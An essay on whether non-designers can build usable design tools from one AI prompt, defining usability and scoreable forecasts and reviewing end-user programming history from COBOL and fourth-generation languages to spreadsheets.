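# Design tools from a single prompt: what AI can do for non-designers, and how past forecasts of end-user software fared

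## What counts as a usable design tool from one prompt, and how to score a forecast

For more than sixty years, people in and around computing have forecast that those who need software would soon make it themselves, without programmers. Researchers call this end-user programming, which means making or changing software mainly for one's own use, by any means from a spreadsheet formula to a written request. AI has revived the forecast. Prompt-to-app tools turn a request in ordinary language into a running application and host it, so someone who has never written code can end up with working software. Whether someone with no design training can get a good design tool this way is a narrower question, and the answer depends heavily on how we define the terms.

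Suppose the owner of a hardware shop types into such a product, "Make me a tool for laying out price labels, where I enter the product and the price, pick a size and print a full sheet." She is a non-designer because she has never studied design or earned money from it, whether or not she can program. Many programmers are non-designers and many designers cannot program, so a finding about non-programmers does not carry over to non-designers, or the reverse.

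She wants a design tool, meaning software for making visual or interface designs, such as a drawing editor, page-layout program or palette generator. The printed label is a design, not a design tool.

### The tool and the design

Claims about AI and design often confuse making a design with making a design tool. If the shop owner had asked for a label for brass hinges at £3.20, she would have received a design, and she would have to ask again when the price went up. A tool has to work for products she does not stock yet. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) makes the same distinction for programs in general, between a program that can run again on different future inputs and a calculation done once by hand.

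Two sources come close to covering the shop owner, a non-designer who wants a design tool, but neither does. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Figma Make, which generates interface designs and prototypes from prompts, and compares the time it saved designers with the time it saved non-designers. The participants made designs rather than design tools. Harper (2026), in *Figma Is Turning Designers Into Plugin Makers*, describes how users of Figma's design software can ask AI to build the plugin they need (an add-on that gives the software a new function) instead of searching for one. A plugin is closer to a real design tool, but the people Harper describes are designers.

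### One prompt

A single prompt is one written request with no later input from the user, however many steps the AI takes on its own. The AI may write forty files, run them and fix any errors. If the user then writes "the prices are too small", the result no longer counts as coming from a single prompt. Nor does it count if she answers a clarifying question, since her answer adds information that the request lacked.

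The definition sets no limit on the prompt's length. Adobe Design's *From idea to interface* describes one-shot prompting as a single, detailed instruction, which is often enough for simpler projects such as a video player component. The same guide recommends first using a planning mode to refine an idea, then asking the model to condense the finished plan into a prompt. Someone who does this submits one prompt at the end, but counting the result as single-prompt would hide most of the work, including an earlier conversation in which they could catch mistakes.

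Long prompts also take time to write. In *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (2026), five blind and low-vision people built their own assistive tools with coding agents, which are AI models that write, run and check code in a loop. One participant wrote long, highly structured opening prompts and got several tools to work with at most one iteration, a better result than she got with any other strategy she tried. Only the tools that needed no iteration would count as single-prompt. Another participant also began with long prompts but found the writing and waiting so slow that he tried something simpler. "One prompt" can therefore mean ten seconds of typing or an afternoon spent drafting a specification, a statement of what the software must do. A demonstration that shows only the result doesn't show how much work went into the prompt.

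### Usable

The standard definition of usability comes from ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), part 11 of the international standard numbered 9241. It defines usability as how far specified users can reach specified goals with a product, in a specified context, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Each term has a definition of its own:

- Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals. For the shop owner, every label carries the right price and the print lands inside the borders of the adhesive sheet.
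- Efficiency is the resources spent relative to the result, such as time, effort, money and materials. If she wastes four sheets of labels to get one good one, the tool does badly here even though she got her labels.
- Satisfaction is how far the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet her needs and expectations.
- The context of use combines the users, their goals and tasks, the resources they have and the environment, including the technical one. Her printer is part of it.

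A tool is usable when the intended people can finish the intended tasks correctly, with reasonable effort and without being put off. An application can start up, look tidy and pass every functional test, yet still be unusable for someone printing labels if the bottom row runs three millimetres off the sheet.

ISO treats usability as an outcome of use and explicitly denies that it is an attribute of a product. Nobody can therefore observe the usability of AI-made software from a screenshot or a video until the intended people have tried the intended tasks. The standard also counts people who rely on a system's output and people who maintain it as users. For a shop's label tool, that includes the customer who reads the label and whoever adjusts the tool when the shop switches to a different label sheet.

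### Three thresholds

"She made her own design tool" can describe very different achievements. Three thresholds keep them apart.

A *personal tool* serves its maker, once or for a while. Burch (2026), who writes about product design, built a tool for shaders (small programs that compute how an image looks on screen) in 15 minutes, to create a single effect for a website. This is typical of end-user programming, in which people usually write code for a short- or medium-term goal rather than to create a durable asset, according to the Interaction Design Foundation's *End-User Development*. Ko and colleagues define the field by that intent, regardless of the programmer's skill. Their examples include a photographer who writes a script to apply the same filters to a hundred photos and a professional developer who writes a helper program for an immediate task.

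The bar for a personal tool can be low because its failures mostly affect its maker. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, the software engineer Willison (2026) accepts vibe coding (making software by prompting and trying the result, without reading the code) for a tool whose bugs hurt only its maker. Those bugs can still do serious harm. *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (Willison, 2025) mentions people who ran up thousands of dollars in charges because their code called a paid service without a spending limit. A label tool that runs on its owner's computer and makes no network connections is among the safest kinds of vibe-coded software.

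A *shared tool* is one that colleagues rely on. For example, the shop's Saturday assistant now prints the labels, but he doesn't know that the owner always leaves the second field blank because filling it breaks the layout. Ko and colleagues say the change happens when the maker starts to intend the program for others. She must then plan for a broader range of uses, and testing matters more. They draw no sharp line between a program for five people and one for fifty. They also warn that a program can become shared without anyone deciding that it should, when someone else finds it useful while it is still full of undiscovered bugs.

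Two writers suggest different standards for shared tools. Shirky (2004), in *Situated Software*, argued that software for a few dozen people who know each other can skip much of what large-scale software needs. At New York University, where he taught, two students built a basic site for rating the professors in a program of about 200 students. It drew more than a thousand votes in 24 hours, though the same students had ignored a national site with far more features. Another group built a tool for bulk purchases without payment protection. The software showed who had not paid and left the group to deal with them. Willison calls vibe coding for other people "grossly irresponsible" because their information is at stake.

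The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A close group can work around a missing feature or shame a late payer, but it cannot undo the leak of a customer list and will not notice a wrong price that looks plausible. Shirky also conceded that the makers of such software would be tied to supporting it, that it would break more easily if the group grew, and that it might not last long. His students could also program, which the shop owner perhaps cannot. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a more recent case closer to hers, in which a primary-school teacher with no background in software development obtained an app in Romanian. Google's product made significant mistakes, and the teacher worked from a specification document. The case is good evidence that a non-programmer can obtain an app, but not that one prompt is enough.

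A *professional replacement* is a product that could replace professional design software for people who earn their living with it. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) gives the classic account of what it takes to turn a program that its author can run on the machine where it was developed into a finished product. Brooks estimated that making the program something anyone can run, repair and extend at least triples its cost, because it needs general inputs, thorough testing and documentation. Making it work as part of a larger system requires precise interfaces and testing in combination with the other parts, which adds another factor of three, so doing both costs nine times as much as the original program.

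These multipliers were one manager's rules of thumb about human labour, and they may no longer hold because AI has changed the price of that labour. The list of extra work is more likely to still apply. A drawing editor alone has requirements that hardly anyone thinks to include in a prompt, and a professional's files must also open correctly at the printer's and on a client's machine.

A prompt cannot give a new tool a history of use. Willison says that in half an hour he can now produce a code repository with a hundred commits, a beautiful introduction and comprehensive tests, and that it looks identical to one somebody laboured over. He therefore gives more weight to whether a person has used the software, ideally every day for two weeks. For large companies buying software to manage customer relations, he suggests the equivalent is six months of successful use at two other giant enterprises.

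### What makes a forecast scoreable

Forecasts about who would make software have been just as loose for decades. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to check the accuracy of old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found that many were hard to check. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 didn't say how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 was precise enough to judge.

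A scoreable forecast has a date, a quantity, a denominator (the total of which the quantity is a part) and a data source that both sides would accept. Without an agreed source, even a precise forecast can be hard to score. Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The two sources available for checking it gave substantially different figures, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

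A verdict on a forecast is also more informative when the forecaster gives a probability and a baseline, but forecasters seldom do. The probability matters because being wrong half the time is poor for someone who claimed 90 percent confidence but good for someone who claimed 50. Without a baseline, such as the trend at the time, an easy forecast earns the same credit as a hard one. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described pundits who appear to make bold predictions but name no conditions, time frame or likelihood. Burch does roughly this when he predicts that "we'll be building our own design tools, as individuals and companies". The prediction has no date or number, so his own 15-minute shader tool is enough to make it true.

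Four kinds of forecast recur in this history, and each has its own weak spot.

Forecasts of how many people will build software depend on whom they count. In 1995 the software engineer Barry Boehm predicted 55 million "performers" of end-user programming in the United States by 2005. *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited* re-examined his method and found that the figure estimated computer users in businesses. The paper's own projections for 2012 differ at least thirtyfold depending on the definition: 90 million people using computers at work, over 55 million using spreadsheets or databases, over 13 million who would describe themselves as programmers, and fewer than 3 million professional programmers.

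*What share of software they will build.* The answer depends on whether the share is of all applications, all hours of use or all money spent on software. When one sentence is enough to make an application, the first share can rise sharply while the other two barely change.

Shirky discussed a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the United States would have 235,000 fewer programmers in ten years. The forecast had a number and a date, but whether it came true would depend on who counts as a programmer. The count might fall if it included only people paid to write code, but he expected it to go "way up" if it included anyone who writes code. He compared the forecast to predicting in the 1980s that there would be fewer typists by 2004. Typing pools vanished over that period, but typing spread everywhere.

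Forecasts of how good the result will be rely on adjectives like "professional" or "production-ready". They can be checked only if someone specifies the users, the tasks and the quality threshold.

### One forecast, five verdicts

An invented example shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. Suppose a columnist wrote in 2025, "Soon most small shops will make their own design tools with AI." Five years later, somebody surveys a town with 1,000 small shops.

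| What the shop has done | Shops | "Most"? |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI to make a label or poster | 700 | Yes |
| Prompted for a label or poster tool and got one that ran | 550 | Yes |
| Used such a tool in the past month | 180 | No |
| Has such a tool that staff other than its maker rely on | 40 | No |
| Dropped its professional design software for one | 5 | No |

The columnist can cite the 70 percent to argue that the forecast came true, and a critic can cite the half a percent to argue that it failed, without either misquoting the survey. The 70 percent is the weakest support for the forecast because it counts designs, not tools. The 55 percent does count tools, but it includes those that an owner opened once and forgot. The two sides may also disagree about whether five years is "soon". And if 400 of the shops were already printing labels from a home-made spreadsheet in 2025, then part of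 the apparent revolution is a change of method.

A forecast that can be scored would read: "By the end of 2030, at least 30 percent of the town's shops with fewer than ten staff will report in the chamber of commerce's yearly survey that, in the past month, they used a label or poster tool that someone in the shop made by prompting." The forecaster would attach a confidence of 70 percent. If the town's figures come from that survey and all 1,000 shops have fewer than ten staff, the result is 18 percent and the forecast is wrong. A forecaster who is 70 percent sure should be wrong three times in ten, so this miss alone doesn't count much against them.

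Most historical forecasts look more like the columnist's, and discarding them all would leave little to study. Muehlhauser allows a verdict on a vague forecast when every reasonable reading gives the same answer, which is a fair rule. When the answers differ, the forecast can't be scored as it stands, and the scorer should give the answer under each reading. If the only available data are for something close to what the forecaster named, such as computer users instead of programmers, the verdict is provisional. A forecast stays open until its date arrives, however likely or unlikely it looks.

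## 1959 to 1989: languages meant to let managers do without programmers

COBOL, short for Common Business-Oriented Language, came out of a meeting at the Pentagon in May 1959. Computer manufacturers, government agencies and large customers wanted a single business language that would run on every maker's machines, and most of them wanted it to use as much simple English as possible. They were willing to give up some power for ease of use, and they hoped the language would let more people state problems to a computer.

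COBOL code looked like English. A scientist using FORTRAN wrote GROSS = HOURS * RATE, while a COBOL programmer wrote MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING GROSS. A payroll manager could read the COBOL line and object if it was wrong. But to write the program, he also had to declare how many digits HOURS could hold, describe the layout of the file it came from and decide what should happen to a worker whose time card was missing, and English verbs didn't help with those tasks.

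COBOL became hugely successful as a language for professionals. Two decades later, Rockart and Flannery studied business staff who did their own computing. In *The Management of End User Computing* (1981), they called the professional department that those staff were trying to get around "the COBOL shop".

### The queue at the computer department

Business staff wanted to avoid long waits for new software. A programmer at a large manufacturer that Rockart and Flannery call APEX said a user would wait at least eight months for the traditional systems group to begin development, and then perhaps years for design and programming. By then, the user's needs would probably have changed. *Replacing Old Applications* (1983), an issue of EDP Analyzer, a newsletter for corporate computing managers, describes executives with perhaps two years of new work already queued.

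Old programs caused much of the delay. In many organisations maintenance took 70 percent of the programming effort, according to the same issue. A department of 100 programmers would have only 30 for new work, and the other 70 would have to maintain whatever those 30 finished as well. Demand was also greater than the official queue showed. EDP Analyzer's *Supporting End User Programming* (1981) mentions small, specialised jobs that were on no backlog list because the professionals thought them too trivial.

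McLean (1979), in *End Users as Application Developers*, proposed that users waiting for applications build their own, without a programmer as middleman. He assumed that companies could not massively expand their computing staff. Efforts to make existing programmers more productive had gone fairly well, but user development could provide further relief. He expected it to reduce the computing department's maintenance work as well as its development work, because users who built their own applications would also change them. With maintenance at 70 percent, that was potentially the larger saving.

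### Martin's new wave

James Martin, a British consultant who had worked at IBM, brought the idea to a much bigger audience. In *Application development without programmers*, Martin (1982) argued that the number of computers was growing far faster than the number of people who could program them, so most future computers would have to do at least part of their work without programmers.

In the preface to *Application development without programmers*, he wrote that application development had changed little in 20 years, "but now a new wave is crashing in". This wave was nonprocedural languages and techniques, which he thought promised to "change the entire fabric of DP development" (DP, or data processing, was then the usual name for corporate computing). Computing staff had always welcomed new hardware, but he thought many of them would instinctively resist this change because it affected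 their own jobs.

Neither the ratio nor the wave came with a date, but Martin was more exact about speed. In *Fourth-Generation Languages* (1985), he used the term only for languages in which people got results in at most a tenth of the time COBOL took. He also wanted non-technical users to be able to learn a useful part of such a language in a two-day course.

These tests measure results, which depend on the job and on who is doing it. A vendor could always pick a report on which its product beat COBOL tenfold. INPUT (1985), a market research firm, quoted a critic who complained that Martin's definition didn't specify what capabilities a fourth-generation language should have, so any vendor could claim to sell one and nobody could check. INPUT's analysts agreed that the term was fuzzy.

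### One report, written twice

The difference between the generations is easiest to see in a small case. Suppose a sales manager wants March sales by region. The file holds four records: March sales of £400 and £250 in the North, a March sale of £300 in the South, and a February sale of £500 in the West. In a procedural language such as COBOL, the programmer spells out how to get the answer. Stripped of its declarations and put into plainer words, the program goes like this:

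```
SORT the sales file by region
READ the first record
SET current region to that record's region
SET total to 0
REPEAT until no records are left:
    IF the record's region is not the current region:
        PRINT current region and total
        SET current region to the record's region
        SET total to 0
    IF the record's month is 3:
        ADD the record's amount to total
    READ the next record
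PRINT current region and total
```

The order of the steps matters. If the programmer leaves out the last line, the report omits its final region without warning. If she forgets to sort the file, the same region can appear several times, each with a partial total.

A fourth-generation language let the user state the result instead. Here is the request in the style of FOCUS, a product that several companies in this history used:

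```
TABLE FILE SALES
SUM AMOUNT
BY REGION
IF MONTH EQ 3
END
```

The request names the file, the figure to add up, the grouping and the condition. It has no loop or running total, because the system already had general routines for sorting, grouping and printing. A data dictionary, a stored description of the files, supplied the remaining details, such as AMOUNT being a number. EDP Analyzer's *'Programming' by End Users* (1981) sums up the difference as telling the computer what to do instead of how to do it.

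The two versions print slightly different reports, which shows that "what" and "how" are harder to separate than the slogan implies. The step-by-step program lists the North with 650, the South with 300 and the West with 0. The FOCUS request removes the February sale before grouping, so the West never appears. A manager looking for regions that sold nothing would miss the only one, in a report that looked complete.

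An application has to take in data as well as report on it, so users needed a fuller set of tools, which vendors sold as data management systems or application generators. To build a log of sales calls, a user first defined the fields of a record. She then laid out an entry screen by typing each field's name where she wanted it, and added checks, such as requiring a valid date or a school code that was in a table. Menus and reports came last. Some systems ran directly from these definitions, while others, known as program generators, used them to write source code that someone then had to compile.

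The most powerful generators were also the most specialized. General Mills, the American food company, replaced nine old accounting systems with a generator called Generation Five. Its commands included "post" and "summarize", and it came with ready-made routines for common accounting functions. General Mills employees told EDP Analyzer that it suited financial systems but might not suit inventory control.

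### What the languages covered

A vice president at Scholastic, the educational publisher, said that a system could be running within a week using NOMAD, another fourth-generation product, if the data were fixed, the logic was straightforward and the user had a fair idea of the reports he wanted. He had built one himself to analyse the reports that sales staff filled in after visiting schools. He defined the file in a few hours, showed the sales manager some trial reports and changed them while the manager sat at the terminal. The vice president guessed that conventional methods would have taken months.

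Nonprocedural languages had less of an advantage in other work. Complex logic still required IF, THEN and DO, and with them the step-by-step thinking these languages were supposed to remove. Mary Rich, a consultant who helped companies replace old systems using a product called RAMIS II, said that coding took very little time but working out how to add new elements took longer. Her team still had to write the entry screens for one loan system in COBOL, because RAMIS II could not yet produce them. EDP Analyzer said it had not heard any advocate suggest that users take over large applications.

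These products offered even less help with design. Their graphics modules drew bar charts, histograms and scatter diagrams from stored figures. The closest thing to a design tool was the "screen painter" for laying out entry forms, and professionals had built it.

### Successes, and who was behind them

The American Society of Corporate Secretaries, with 13 employees, comes closest to what Martin had in mind. Its administrator of member services picked a system called CREATE, programmed the membership files himself, then added files for seminars, regional meetings and a survey. He could set up a new file, enter records and print a report in a few minutes while a visitor watched. At Lincoln National Life, an insurer in Indiana, a law library employee wrote her first program after a month on the company's system. It let colleagues print abstracts on a chosen subject, a service the library had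 never offered.

Both jobs were modest, with simple files, and both worked. In other cases the "end user" already had computing experience, and sometimes specialists had prepared the system. Scholastic's vice president used to run the company's data processing. Dart Industries, a holding company, deliberately began with employees who had experience with computers. Before any of them typed a request, three specially trained people had connected FOCUS to the company's database and written 20 standard reports.

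The most dramatic time saving at Lincoln National also came from a professional programmer. The computing department had estimated that an accounting system in COBOL would take 16 work-months. One of its programmers built a version in two weeks with a nonprocedural language called INFO, and the accountants spent three more weeks asking for changes. Even if all five weeks count as his labour, he was about 14 times faster than the estimate, which passes Martin's test, but others had already finished the design. The accountants disliked the official version because it lacked the changes they had asked for in the trial one.

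Users at Irving Trust, a New York bank, tried something bigger. They wanted to replace a system that tracked customers' transactions, but the conventional approach of writing a full specification first had failed because they could not say exactly what they wanted. With help from FOCUS consultants, they rebuilt the system themselves over about 15 months of part-time work. They found the coding easy but were surprised by problems they had not met in the several small systems they had built before. The system needed security features, internal auditors had to examine it because it might one day produce customers' bills, and the number of transactions made testing hard. The bank got a system that met its needs, and the manager of its support group concluded that users should replace small systems this way but probably not ones with large databases.

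### The programmers in the accounts department

EDP Analyzer looked for companies that were trying something new, which favours success stories. Two studies of who was doing the work are less favourable to the slogan.

Rockart and Flannery interviewed about 30 people at APEX, where more than 3,000 employees used an internal system for end-user computing, mostly through a terse mathematical language called APL. Most of these "end users" did no programming and ran menus and models that somebody else had built. Early data from six other companies suggested that such people made up 70 to 80 percent of users generally. About 10 percent wrote applications for themselves, and another 5 to 10 percent were local experts who wrote them for everyone else. Several of these experts, whose job titles were "financial analyst" or "market researcher", estimated that they spent over 80 percent of their time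 coding.

According to a manager at APEX, people did their own programming at first. As use grew, small groups of skilled colleagues formed in each department, and everyone else gradually stopped writing code and went to them. These groups became middlemen, a role the company had taken away from programmers.

The newcomers were quick and understood the business, but they felt that documentation was not part of their job. One of them maintained a model that set each region's sales targets, which were used in the salesmen's bonus system. He had not adequately documented the model. APEX had standards for critical systems, but the user decided whether a system was critical, so the standards rarely applied.

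In Europe, *End-User Computing* (Chang, 1982) gathered evidence from 50 organisations for the consultancy Butler Cox. It describes six large systems that users, or the local experts among them, had built and that were paying for themselves. A production engineer and his assistant, with help from a freelance programmer, had written about 35,000 lines of Fortran to schedule a factory's work. A management accountant had read textbooks on system design and written 25,000 lines of Basic over four years, enough to run more than half of the accounting functions at his site. Only two of the six systems relied mainly on the new kind of language. The other four relied on conventional programming languages, and users sometimes had help from professional programmers. Two programmers from a software house, for example, worked with an insurance company's actuary on his system.

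Computing departments had nominated most of the users Chang's team interviewed, so the sample leans towards people who did well. The team also heard of two failures. A production manager who had played with a Sinclair ZX81 at home tried to automate his factory's load planning on a small Tandy computer. He could spare only a few hours a week. He brought in a consultant, but a year later the programs were still unfinished. Another user bought a package for managing a fleet of vehicles, then discovered that his data was on greasy, barely readable cards in the maintenance depots.

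McLean's hope about maintenance partly came true. Chang's team found that users treated it as a natural part of their work, while computing staff often saw it as a chore for juniors. The production engineers spent about 20 percent of their time on it and the accountant between 5 and 10 percent. But users seldom wrote the documentation others would need to take over. When a few tried to hand their applications to the computing department, the department usually refused because the documentation was missing.

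### The information centres

Companies that wanted more end-user programming, under some control, set up information centres. IBM Canada opened one in 1974 with four analysts and a manager. The staff refused to write programs for users. They taught a two-and-a-half-day introductory course in which each person wrote a program for a real problem at work, and they sat with users who got stuck. By 1981 the centre served over 800 of the company's roughly 11,000 employees, who accounted for 25 percent of all its computer use. Over the same period, the share of the professionals' effort spent on maintenance fell from 70 to 32 percent. The centre probably deserves some of the credit, though much else could have changed in those seven years.

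Other large companies followed in the early 1980s, and the personal computer gave the centres more to do. EDP Analyzer's *Some Users Want Their Own Computers* (1982) already described users who had moved on from wanting to program to wanting their own machines. By the end of the decade the enthusiasm had cooled. Cohen (1990), in *Information Centres in the 1990s*, another Butler Cox paper, cites a survey of American mainframe sites where the number of centres grew between 1985 and 1988, but by less than the sites had planned. Costs were rising, service was getting worse, and senior managers had begun to ask what the centres were for. Quaker Oats closed its centre, saying it had done its job.

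Corning, the glass and ceramics maker, had about 3,000 users by then and called supporting them "a black hole", because the more it gave them, the more they wanted. It surveyed one department and found that most people used ready-made packages, although a surprising number also wrote applications. They preferred to ask a colleague for help. Corning therefore made it a policy to give the most knowledgeable colleagues official support roles, much as APEX's departments had done on their own. The first person in such a role spent a fifth of his time on support.

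### Scoring the forecasts

Martin's prediction that most computers would work at least partly without programmers is correct as worded. By 1990 a typical office computer ran a word processor, a spreadsheet and perhaps a database, and its owner employed no programmer, but professionals at software companies had written those programs. If Martin meant that users would develop their own applications, as the title of his book suggests, the evidence supports his prediction only for a minority of users.

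His tenfold gain in speed holds for reports and small systems but not for the larger projects. General Mills spent 15 months using its generator on a job that its project manager thought would have been a "multi-year effort" in COBOL, a good saving but much less than tenfold.

In 1981 some people predicted that the backlog would shrink once users did the work themselves, while EDP Analyzer warned that it could easily grow, because users would want more as they got more. Two years later the newsletter was still writing about a two-year backlog, and Corning's experience closely fits the warning. This evidence favors the pessimists, but only provisionally, because a proper comparison would need figures from the same companies before and after users started doing the work themselves.

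Robert Benjamin of Xerox made the most precise forecast of the period. Rockart and Flannery report that in a February 1981 speech he estimated that end users would take up 75 percent of his company's computing facility by the end of the decade. Benjamin's *Information Technology in the 1990s* (1982) followed with a scenario for 1990 based on a model that Xerox used internally. His 75 percent estimate was well above the 20 to 40 percent that Rockart and Flannery found at the more advanced companies, but it was close to the trend. At APEX, end-user computing took 25 percent of operating costs, and its use was growing by almost 25 percent a year while the total budget grew by 10 percent. Nine more years at those rates would have brought its share to roughly 79 percent.

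Whether Benjamin's forecast was right depends on what "computing facility" means. If it includes the personal computers on people's desks, he was very probably right, since these machines offered far more processing power per dollar than mainframes. If it means only the central machines, the forecast can't be checked without Xerox's figures for 1990. *The Convergence of Organizational and End-User Computing* (McLean and Kappelman, 1992) also reports, from a survey of senior computing executives at consumer-goods manufacturers, that the line between end-user computing and traditional systems had blurred. Even if end users did account for 75 percent of use, that would be weak evidence about who built the software, because many users built none.

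Benjamin revisited his 1982 predictions a decade later in *Critical IT Issues* and extended his forecast to 2000. The paper opens with an executive driving to work while a program "she has instructed" delivers her messages in the order she likes.

In *The Future of Programming*, Wasserman and Gutz (1982) predicted that programming by users would become "very common" in the long term, by which they meant the early 21st century, so the 1980s can't refute the forecast. They saw database query languages as forerunners of tools that would let users do common programming tasks themselves. Whether the forecast came true is hard to judge because "very common" has no threshold and the answer depends on what counts as programming. In the 2012 projections from a re-examination of Boehm's estimate, most Americans who used a computer at work also used spreadsheets or databases. The forecast was right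 if that counts as programming, but doubtful if it covers only people who would have called themselves programmers, who were about one in seven.

Their medium-term forecast was more accurate. They expected companies to switch from custom-made systems to cheap, off-the-shelf software on small computers by the end of the century. Companies did, which explains why so many computers didn't need their own programmers.

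### Dijkstra and Brooks

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought programming in English was a mistake. In 1975 he wrote that projects to promote it were "intrinsically doomed to fail", and he explained why in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978). He argued that formal notation, which people tend to see as a burden imposed by machines, helps them because a few simple rules exclude nonsense that is nearly impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He believed Greek mathematics stalled because it relied on words and pictures, and that mathematics advanced again only with the symbols of Viète, Descartes and their successors. He suspected that ordinary language seems easy because it lets people make mistakes without noticing them.

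The sales report example partly supports his view. "Show me March sales by region" leaves open whether to count an order placed in March and shipped in April, and whether to subtract returned goods. A colleague would ask about these details or guess from experience.

Advocates of the new languages had two replies. The first was that they were not offering unrestricted English. A FOCUS user had a small vocabulary with fixed meanings and had to choose a field by name, so the language was formal in Dijkstra's sense even if it read like a memo. The second was that users could look at the result and correct it, as Scholastic's sales manager did. This is a strong reply when the mistake is visible, but users can easily overlook a region missing from a list. Partly for that reason, some organisations in Chang's survey had their computing or audit departments vet certain applications. Dijkstra's verdict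 held through the 1980s, when restricted languages prospered and unrestricted English did not replace them. He set no time limit on it, however, and language models have since reopened the question.

Fred Brooks made a different objection in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He divided the work of making software into two parts. The essential part is deciding what the software should do, including which data it holds, how the data relate and which rules apply in each case. The accidental part is expressing those decisions in a programming language and getting the program to run. Better languages reduce only the accidental part, and Brooks thought earlier advances had already removed most of it.

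If a project takes 100 days and 40 of them go into deciding what to build, a perfect language that eliminated the other 60, the accidental part, would make the project two and a half times as fast. A tenfold gain is possible only if the accidental part takes at least 90 of the 100 days. Brooks therefore predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

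This seems to contradict Martin, who had made a tenfold gain part of his definition. Both can be right, because they had different jobs in mind. A report of March sales by region takes a minute to specify but days to write in COBOL. Irving Trust's system was easy to code, and the project still took 15 months.

Defenders of the new languages could answer that making code easier to write also makes it easier to decide what to build. Irving Trust's users, who had failed to write a specification, found out what they wanted by building features and letting colleagues try them. Brooks largely agreed. He thought clients could not state their requirements completely and correctly before trying some versions, so he recommended quick prototypes. But trying a prototype reveals only what users happen to notice. Irving Trust's users hadn't thought about security or audit, and trying out reports would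 not have reminded them.

Brooks's ten-year forecast ended in 1996, but there was no agreed measure of productivity to test it against. In 1995 he had estimated that the accidental share of the work was about half or less, and said that measurement could in principle settle the question. People disagree about whether language models have changed the answer.

In the same essay, Brooks wrote that perhaps the most powerful productivity strategy for many organisations was to give personal computers to employees who knew nothing about computing, along with good general programs for writing, drawing, filing and spreadsheets, and then to "turn them loose".

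## 1979 to 2005: spreadsheets and other software that end users did build

The spreadsheet was the one general program on Brooks's list that turned its users into programmers, mostly without their noticing. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, came out in 1979. It copied accountants' columnar paper as a grid with lettered columns and numbered rows. Each cell holds a label, a number or a formula that computes a value from other cells. When a number changes, the program recalculates every formula that depends on it.

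The sales manager who wanted March sales by region could set up her report like this:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Region | March sales |
| 2 | North | 650 |
| 3 | South | 300 |
| 4 | West | 0 |
| 5 | Total | =SUM(B2:B4) |

Cell B5 shows 950. If a late order raises the South to 400, the total changes to 1,050 at once. The West, which disappeared from the FOCUS report, still appears here because she typed its name herself. She also had to find the North's total of 650, which FOCUS would have added up from the raw records.

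Spreadsheets sold far more copies than any fourth-generation language. Nardi and Miller (1991), in *Twinkling lights and nested loops*, cite sales of about five million since 1986, second only to text editors. Microsoft (1996) counted 30 million users of Excel alone.

### Why it caught on

Bonnie Nardi and James Miller of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories interviewed eleven spreadsheet users and went through their files with them. In *The spreadsheet interface* (1990), they concluded that the biggest advantage of spreadsheets was motivational. After a few hours, a beginner had a small working program for a problem she cared about, whereas in the same time with a general programming language she might have finished an exercise.

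Spreadsheets also required little learning. Users had to understand only that a cell is a variable and that a function relates one variable to others, and most got by with fewer than ten functions. To add eight numbers, they wrote SUM(C1:C8), without managing a loop or a running total. One accountant, whom the researchers call Jennifer, had used spreadsheets for about five years and could nest one condition inside another, but she had never learned to repeat an operation over a range of cells. She could hardly have worked in a traditional programming language without that skill.

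FOCUS requests were short too, so brevity alone can't explain the difference. A FOCUS user queried a company database, often one that specialists had connected for her, and then read the answer. A spreadsheet user had her figures in front of her and typed each formula into the cell where its result would appear, so she could see one result before writing the next formula.

This helped people who did not yet know what they wanted. Jeremy, another of the eleven, had to write business plans for joint ventures with foreign companies. He could have asked programmers for help but found it easier to build the models himself, because he discovered the relevant variables along the way. He described a series of "false endings", when he thought he had finished and then saw he had forgotten something. In Brooks's terms, the spreadsheet helped with the essential part of the work, deciding what to compute,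 as well as the coding.

Nardi and Miller found participants by informal referral among people who already used spreadsheets. Their interviews are good evidence of what kept users going, but not of how many people tried a spreadsheet and gave up.

### Baseball scores and knitting patterns

Nardi (1993) generalized from these findings in *A Small Matter of Programming*, arguing that people readily learn formal notation when it describes something that interests them. Many people had assumed that such notation put ordinary users off.

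One of her examples is the baseball scoresheet. Each fielding position has a number, so "DP, 5-4-3" records a double play that went from the third baseman to the second baseman to the first baseman. American parents learn this code when children's leagues recruit them to keep score. Her other main example is a knitting pattern for a blanket. It defines two cable stitches once and then refers to them by abbreviations, much as a program uses subroutines. It also has a rule that applies only to wrong-side rows, which is a condition, and an instruction to repeat rows 1 to 40, which is a loop.

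Nardi also cited experiments on reasoning in which Nigerian children sorted familiar plants and animals correctly but did poorly with pictures of triangles and circles. In other studies, people solved a logic puzzle more easily when it involved cars and trains than when it involved letters and numbers. She concluded that end users had trouble with the programming languages, not with programming itself. They needed languages whose basic operations they already knew from their work, as James Martin had hoped in 1967. She agreed with Dijkstra about the value of formal notation, but she wanted a different notation for each kind of work.

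The scoresheet and the knitting pattern only partly support Nardi's argument. A scorer records a game and a knitter follows someone else's pattern, so neither has to invent a procedure. Spreadsheet users did have to invent procedures, which makes them much better evidence. Nardi's argument also suggests that a non-designer will find a design tool harder to specify than a budget. An accountant already knows what a correct budget looks like, while the owner of the hardware shop knows her prices but may not know how to lay out a label.

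Nardi acknowledged that task-specific languages were expensive to build. The ones that succeeded, in spreadsheets, statistics packages and computer-aided design (CAD), had large markets. Label printing in hardware shops was too small a market for anyone to develop a language for it.

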